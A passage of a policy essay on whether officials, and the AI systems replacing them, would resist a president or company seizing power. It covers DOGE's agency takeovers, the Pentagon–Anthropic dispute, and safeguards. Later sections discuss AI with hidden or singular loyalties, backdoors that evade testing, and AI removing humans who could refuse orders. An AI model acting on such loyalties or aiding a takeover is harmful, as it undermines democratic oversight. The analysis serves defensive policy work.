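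Trump's order of January 20, 2025, told agencies to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records and systems. On the evening of February 1, DOGE members also tried to enter areas for classified material at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk*, a ruling by a federal judge in Maryland, finds that they lacked the necessary clearances. The agency's director for security, John Vorhees, and his deputy, Brian McGill, tried to keep them out. The two officials had a good legal argument, since the president's order covered only unclassified records.

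Musk reportedly phoned a senior official to demand access and threatened to call the US Marshals. The team got in, and Vorhees and McGill were put on leave for trying to stop it. A DOGE official has said that nobody saw classified material without a proper clearance. By February 7, less than a week later, customs officers were occupying the headquarters.

The judge ruled on March 18 that DOGE's shutdown of the agency had probably violated the Constitution. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk* shows that the government quickly asked for a stay. An appeals court granted one ten days after the ruling. Vorhees and McGill resisted for perhaps a few hours, but even a preliminary ruling from the courts took weeks.

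The takeover of the US Institute of Peace involved more police. Congress had created the institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation that researches how to end conflicts, and had limited the president's power to dismiss its board. The judgment in *United States Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes the takeover. On Friday, March 14, 2025, the White House dismissed the appointed board members by email without giving a reason. The three remaining members, who included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, named Kenneth Jackson as the institute's new president. Staff turned DOGE away that day, and did so again when it returned with FBI agents.

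Federal officers then pressured individuals. On Sunday two FBI agents visited a security manager who was at home on medical leave. An agent called Colin O'Brien, the institute's chief security officer, and told him that the Justice Department was investigating him over Friday's refusal. The agent already knew that the institute disputed Jackson's authority, and said he was "hyper aware" of the legal issues. A senior federal prosecutor warned the institute's lawyer that he would criminally investigate anyone who obstructed access to the institute's computers.

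O'Brien feared that DOGE would also pressure Inter-Con, the private company that guarded the building, so the institute suspended the company's contract. Inter-Con's guards still came on Monday and got in with a key they hadn't returned. In a sworn statement quoted in Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Strong-Armed USIP Security Contractors to Switch Sides*, O'Brien said an Inter-Con executive had told him that DOGE threatened to cancel all the company's federal contracts if it didn't help. Those contracts were worth about $209 million. An agency that relies on private guards can therefore lose control of its building to anyone with the power to cancel the guard company's other contracts.

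The institute's leaders called the Washington police to report a trespass. But the US Attorney's Office had also contacted the police, and the Metropolitan Police Department's *MPD Statement on Response to Call for Service* (2025) says prosecutors told officers that Jackson was lawfully in charge. Jackson showed the officers documents supporting this. O'Brien opened the door to the police at about 5:30 p.m., and an officer held it open for Jackson and the DOGE staff, according to ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals. The police then escorted O'Brien and his colleagues out.

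The police had little reason to doubt a prosecutor and a signed resolution. Two days later, Judge Beryl Howell called the events "deeply troubling" but declined to intervene, as JURIST's *Federal court declines to block DOGE takeover of US Institute of Peace* (2025) reports. On May 19 she ruled that Trump had dismissed the board unlawfully and that everything Jackson and his successor had done was void. By then nearly all of the institute's roughly 400 employees had lost their jobs, and the government had taken its building. An appeals court suspended her ruling, and in November 2025 it refused to lift part of that suspension while it waited for a Supreme Court decision in another case, according to Alpert, Vayda and Canady's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025).

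None of this gave public powers to a company. The institute's building went to the government's property agency, not to one of Musk's firms, and Congress could still have passed a law to protect the institute. But a president who wanted to put a company in charge of an agency could use the same documents and threats.

Some security agencies resisted one of Musk's demands. On February 22, he announced that federal employees would receive an email asking what they had done that week, and that failing to reply would count as resigning. The heads of the FBI and the intelligence community, both Trump appointees, told their staff not to answer, as did the Pentagon at first. They wanted to protect secrets and their authority over their employees, and the government's personnel office soon said that nobody had to reply. An agency can evidently ignore a powerful businessman if its own chief tells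 it to and the president doesn't insist that it comply. The test would have been much harder if Trump had ordered those chiefs to make their staff reply.

### A refusal in Canada

Unlike the Serious Fraud Office, Canadian prosecutors did not give in when their prime minister sided with a company. In 2018 the engineering company SNC-Lavalin faced charges of fraud and of bribing officials in Libya. It wanted a settlement that would spare it a conviction, which could have barred it from federal contracts. Kathleen Roussel, the director of public prosecutions, decided not to negotiate one. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and his staff then pressed the attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, to overrule her, arguing that a conviction would lead to job losses.

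Wilson-Raybould refused, and in January 2019 Trudeau moved her to a less important ministry. A few weeks later, the press reported the pressure on her. She resigned from the cabinet and described the pressure to a parliamentary committee. Her successor never ordered Roussel to settle. That August, Canada's ethics commissioner concluded that Trudeau had broken the conflict-of-interest law, and in December a subsidiary of the company pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay 280 million Canadian dollars.

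Trudeau removed the attorney general who had refused and still didn't get what he wanted. This is probably partly because Canadian law requires an attorney general who overrules the director of public prosecutions to do so in writing and publish the instruction. Private pressure was therefore not enough, and after the story broke, signing would have been very damaging politically for any successor. Resisting was also easier in some ways than in the other cases, because Trudeau argued mainly about jobs, not terrorism, and never defied a refusal. Prosecutors also don't carry guns, so their independence is weak evidence of what soldiers would do.

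### Comparing the cases

| Case | Legal cover | What happened to the people who objected | Did any agency refuse as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pullman, 1894 | A court order and federal statutes | Cleveland overruled the governor but couldn't dismiss him | No |
| BAE, 2006 | The director's discretion, backed by security advice | They kept their posts | The SFO did in January, then gave way in December |
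| Guptas, from 2011 | None made public | All three intelligence chiefs left | No |
| Musk's team, 2025 | An executive order and a board resolution | USAID's security chiefs were put on leave, and police escorted the institute's staff out | Only over an email, when agency heads said not to reply |
| SNC-Lavalin, 2018–19 | None, because no attorney general would sign an instruction | Trudeau moved the attorney general | Yes, the prosecutors |

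Legal cover seems to have mattered most when officers had to act in public, and much less when a leader wanted an agency to stop doing something. The soldiers in Chicago and the police at the Institute of Peace could point to a document, and neither group had to decide whether it was valid. Leaders didn't always need to remove objectors, since the SFO gave way without anyone there losing a job. Removing them didn't always work either, as Trudeau's case shows.

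We can't tell from five cases how often agencies refuse. We know about the Guptas because Zuma lost office and an inquiry followed, and about DOGE because people sued. There may be no record if an intelligence chief quietly tells a president that he won't protect a friend's company and the president drops the idea, or if the chief agrees to protect it.

These cases are a poor guide to an open breach, because no leader in them asked troops to detain legislators for a company. An officer who would escort a new manager into an office building might well balk at detaining legislators. The cases are much closer to a gradual transfer by contract, which would also consist of requests to open a door, close a file or hand over a password. The record on such requests is discouraging. At USAID, for example, two security officials with a strong legal objection delayed the team for only one evening.

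The two agencies that held out against pressure from the top of government were the SFO, which did so for most of a year, and the Canadian prosecutors, who never gave in. In both cases the law gave the decision to a particular official, and the prime minister couldn't lawfully make it for them. American soldiers, FBI agents and intelligence officers have no comparable protection. Nearly all the officials who would decide whether to investigate or guard an AI company work for someone the president can dismiss.

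## Would it be different if the company built the agencies' AI?

A president who dismisses an unwilling official has always had to find a willing one. Nixon needed Bork, and Fujimori needed tank crews. If software could do these people's work, the president might not need anyone to agree, and the company that built the software might decide how it behaved.

The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses this worry in detail. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and their power is limited because these people can refuse to cooperate. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove that limit.

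A leader could replace staff with AI that has singular loyalty, meaning its makers built it to obey one person or small group above the law and the institution it serves. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's examples, a military facing a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander in chief. The makers train the robots to follow both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

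AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the agency that bought it while working for someone else. Davidson and his colleagues think the heads of AI companies are best placed to arrange this, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed. A few executives or officials could instead keep exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

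A president and a company working together would be more dangerous than either alone. The president can order agencies to install a system, and the company decides how to train it.

"AI-Enabled Coups" argued in April 2025 that all three dangers required AI far more capable than anything available then, including systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and robots that can replace soldiers. It called this plausible within five or ten years but acknowledged wide disagreement. The argument is therefore mostly a forecast. But agencies already use commercial AI, so we can ask how much they depend on its suppliers, whether officers rely on it to know what is happening, and whether it leaves fewer people who could refuse orders.

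### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence about leverage comes from a dispute in which the president opposed the company. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a language model made by the frontier AI company Anthropic, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

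According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026, that he had many other vendors, and that they would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

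Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff passed on instructions to cancel everything "ASAP". By the end of the following week, nobody at the Treasury could use Claude. All of them were acting on a social media post by the president, and the statute that Hegseth invoked did not let him exclude a supplier from other agencies. This shows that officials needed little explanation before acting on the president's opinion of an AI company. It is weak evidence that they would help a company seize power, because agencies are allowed to change their software.

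Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | The ban was illegal and punished Anthropic for its criticism | The exclusion was legal and resulted from a contract dispute |
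| Effect | An injunction against the broader ban | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the rulings can coexist because the second law is broader. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. No decision is known. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

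Each side hurt the other, but neither gave in. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it had a record stock market listing on November 19. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain besides weapons developers, and said Anthropic's terms kept those developers from using Claude for their work.

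Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection matters to anyone who fears that an AI company might seize power, since a company with a veto over military operations would already have some of the army's power. But the president's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, so the phrase "all lawful uses" would restrain neither the president nor the company if the president were on its side.

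### Dependence on a supplier

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, though Hegseth had allowed six. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, citing the BBC, reports that staff were still using Claude in late September for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and that Claude had supported operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that such tools are hard to remove once an agency has built them into its systems. In October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

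Even the ban had exceptions. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The White House was also discussing Mythos with the company, so the agencies weren't necessarily defying anyone. But the government evidently wanted the model enough to deal with a firm it had just called a threat.

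Seven months is far too long if a takeover lasts days or weeks, but an agency doesn't have to replace a company's software before arresting its executives. In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down the models it had supplied. The FBI could have raided the company's headquarters without the Pentagon losing access to Claude. Other suppliers may have more control. A firm that runs its software on its own computers can cut off a customer, and one that sends frequent updates can change what the product does.

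So in late 2026 agencies do depend on their AI suppliers, but only to a limited extent, at least for models installed in this way. The larger problem for officers who wanted to act against a company is that they couldn't cancel its contracts. Hegseth could remove Claude because the president agreed with him, but a colonel who distrusted a company the president favored would have to keep using its software.

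### What officers know

Officers decide whether to refuse orders partly by guessing what other officers will do, so anyone who controls their information has some influence over that decision. Suppose a commander starts each day with a summary written by the company's AI. If the summary left out that two generals had refused to move their troops, he might conclude that everyone else was obeying.

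The Pentagon already uses AI for summaries of this kind. According to TVN24, analysts study satellite images and drone footage with Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organizing intelligence, which is run by the data company Palantir. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

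But the known uses concern foreign enemies. There is no public evidence that American officers depend on such a system to learn what their own government is doing. During a crisis in Washington, they would also have telephones and television, just as South Korean officers in 2024 could watch a livestream of legislators gathering.

A company in Anthropic's position couldn't rewrite the commander's summary that morning either. It can't see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before using it. The company would have to train a bias into the model beforehand and get it past those tests. The Pentagon said Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That is only partly reassuring, because nobody can fully check what training has put into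 any large model.

The president's side might benefit sooner from AI that watches the officers. In his negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. A White House that could easily search its employees' messages would know which generals had doubts and could replace them before giving an order. The software wouldn't need a hidden loyalty to do this, since it would be doing what its lawful user asked.

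### Fewer people to persuade

A sceptic can fairly point out that AI hasn't replaced the people who would have to carry out an open breach. Soldiers would still have to detain the legislators, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

But a gradual transfer of power depends more on office workers than on soldiers, and AI can replace some office workers. In the earlier example of a takeover of payment systems, 20 engineers who were each 90% likely to cooperate had about a 12% chance of all cooperating. If AI does the work of 15 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If only two people are needed, the chance is 81%.

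These numbers are invented, and no source shows how many federal engineers AI could replace today. The example still suggests that the danger would grow well before anyone built a robot army. A president might also find it easier to choose five loyal engineers than 20.

The law does little to slow the military's replacement of people with AI. A later Forethought article on government use of AI notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose models such as Claude. The article also suggests that commanders who refused orders in South Korea probably prevented a worse outcome, and raises the question of who would refuse if AI had replaced them. But much of what helped in Seoul was that people obeyed half-heartedly, and an AI that obeyed the same orders would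 presumably carry them out with full effort.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The American government and AI companies grew closer in the fall of 2026. In late September, Trump hosted the heads of leading companies at the White House. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reports that he said they had signed a voluntary accord under which they would, in effect, police themselves. Amodei signed it while the Pentagon was still excluding his company, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*.

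Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is a former corporate lawyer and securities regulator who became intelligence director only in August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the group's other leaders as Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group will review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and failures. It will recommend better responses, including ones the government can carry out under its existing powers. It will also advise on what role the government should play in overseeing AI.

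None of this is evidence of a plot, and the government was fighting one of the accord's signatories in court. A single group could also help Washington respond faster if a company did something dangerous.

The arrangement would still suit a president who had already chosen a company. The officials who oversee military technology, competition law and federal personnel policy meet in one group that reports to him. And because the accord is voluntary, an official who discovered a company breaking it might have no legal violation to report.

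### Would a president share power with a company?

A president may have no reason to share power with a company. When Trump banned Anthropic, he wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", and Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" would not. A president who can blacklist a firm, or threaten to compel it under the Defense Production Act, can get much of what he wants from it without giving it any authority.

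This makes a true partnership less likely. A president might still need one if the company could offer something he couldn't buy, such as help staying in office after his term. Each partner would also have reason to fear the other. Davidson and his colleagues point out that a new ruler could use AI to replace even his closest supporters, so an executive who built a system loyal only to the president might become unnecessary once it worked. The president, if he relied on the company's system, could never be sure whose orders it put first.

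It may not matter much to a soldier or an FBI agent who is really in charge. If a president uses a company to take over Congress's powers and keeps them all himself, that is still a self-coup, and the soldier or agent faces the same choice about whether to help.

Competition is a better safeguard against a company that acts alone. During the dispute the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to TVN24, so no single firm could use the Pentagon's dependence on it as leverage. Rivals would also have the motive and expertise to expose a competitor's hidden loyalty. And a company can't easily keep exclusive access to powerful AI if others soon build something similar.

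Competition protects much less against a president who can choose among the competitors. In his remark about other vendors, Hegseth warned that a company that objected would be replaced by one that didn't. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also have made it easier to exclude suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on the majority's reading, the government could call a firm a supply chain risk merely because it can push software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A president could use this power against his favored company's rivals. The government would have to justify each exclusion, but the court let Hegseth act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterward.

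### AI that follows the law

One proposed remedy is to train the AI systems that governments use to obey the law and not just their users' instructions, an approach called law-following AI. An AI that replaced the colonel who might have refused to arrest senators would also have to refuse. Forethought's article on government use supports this idea but says that basic questions remain open, including which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break them.

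Suppose the president gave an AI system the four orders from the cyberattack scenario, which range from guarding the data center to detaining legislators. A system that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would refuse to plan the arrests but would probably help with the data center and the network, as soldiers would.

A stricter system could also refuse doubtful orders. Software would then be settling disputes between Congress and the president that military courts wouldn't let Michael New raise at his trial. Whoever trained the system would have chosen which reading of the Constitution it followed. In this scenario, that could be the company seizing power, which would then be deciding whether its own actions were legal.

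The system could also be misled about the facts by the kind of warrant and terrorism briefing that might lead a soldier to arrest legislators. Even if it had been trained on every relevant court decision, it might still fail to detect that the briefing was false.

Software also lacks the variety of a human staff. If 20 officers each have an independent 10% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If 20 copies of one model receive the same order and the same information, they may all respond the same way, so the chance could stay near 10%. Similarly, a model that wrongly judged a lawful order to be illegal might refuse it everywhere at once, perhaps during a real attack.

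Giving software a smaller job than ruling on legality would therefore be safer. It could recognize a short list of situations, such as an operation against legislators, judges or a polling place, and stop until a named official outside the president's chain of command had approved. It would still make errors, but it wouldn't have to decide whether there was an insurrection. A president could order technicians to remove the list, but they would know what they were removing, and any of them could refuse or tell Congress.

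### Rules written by developers

Davidson and his colleagues want companies to adopt rules against helping with coups, both in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in government contracts. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, for example, forbids it to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and a specialized government model may work under different rules.

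The dispute with the Pentagon also showed that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, and because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used its model, it might never have learned of a violation.

Building the limits into the model would solve that problem but create a legal one. The D.C. Circuit majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive acts. If the majority's reading stands, a company that trained a military model to refuse to help with a self-coup could be excluded for it. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports a similar argument from Anthropic, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment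 for refusing Pentagon demands.

A company's own rules are also weakest against the people who run it. An executive who wanted power could order engineers to train a version of the AI without those rules. The Forethought report therefore recommends outside audits and security that even senior executives can't bypass. These measures depend on engineers who would notice and object, so the measures would work better now than after AI had taken over most of the engineering.

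Congress could solve the legal problem by requiring the rules itself. The Pentagon could hardly call a supplier a threat for building what the law required, and officers could cite a public law passed by elected legislators. Forethought's article suggests using the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway.

### Logs and second signatures

One advantage of AI over a human official is that it can record everything it does. The same article proposes that agencies log all their use of AI, preserve the logs as federal records, and automatically report suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. An investigator could then find out who asked for a list of legislators' phone numbers, and when, without relying on anyone's memory.

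The answer depends on who can read the logs. The government version of Claude already records a risk score for each request, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but Anthropic can't see the scores. This sensibly keeps military secrets from a private company, but if the Pentagon misused the system, the Pentagon would hold the evidence. The evidence would be harder to hide if the intelligence committees had a copy of the logs, although they would need staff and software able to search it.

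Logs may only help after a takeover has failed, but divided authority could slow one while it was happening. Forethought's article suggests requiring several people to authorize the use of autonomous weapons, limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, and restricting where the weapons can operate. Requiring two officials to approve the weapons' use inside the United States would achieve little if the president could fire both. The rule would be much stronger if one were a judge, as with many surveillance warrants, though the president would object that a judge was interfering with his command of the military.

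Forethought's article acknowledges that some of these rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, which matters if foreign rivals don't slow down too. A general defending against a missile attack also has no time to ask a judge for permission. But the rules most relevant to a self-coup could apply only to force or surveillance aimed at Americans at home, where an hour's delay would rarely lose a war.
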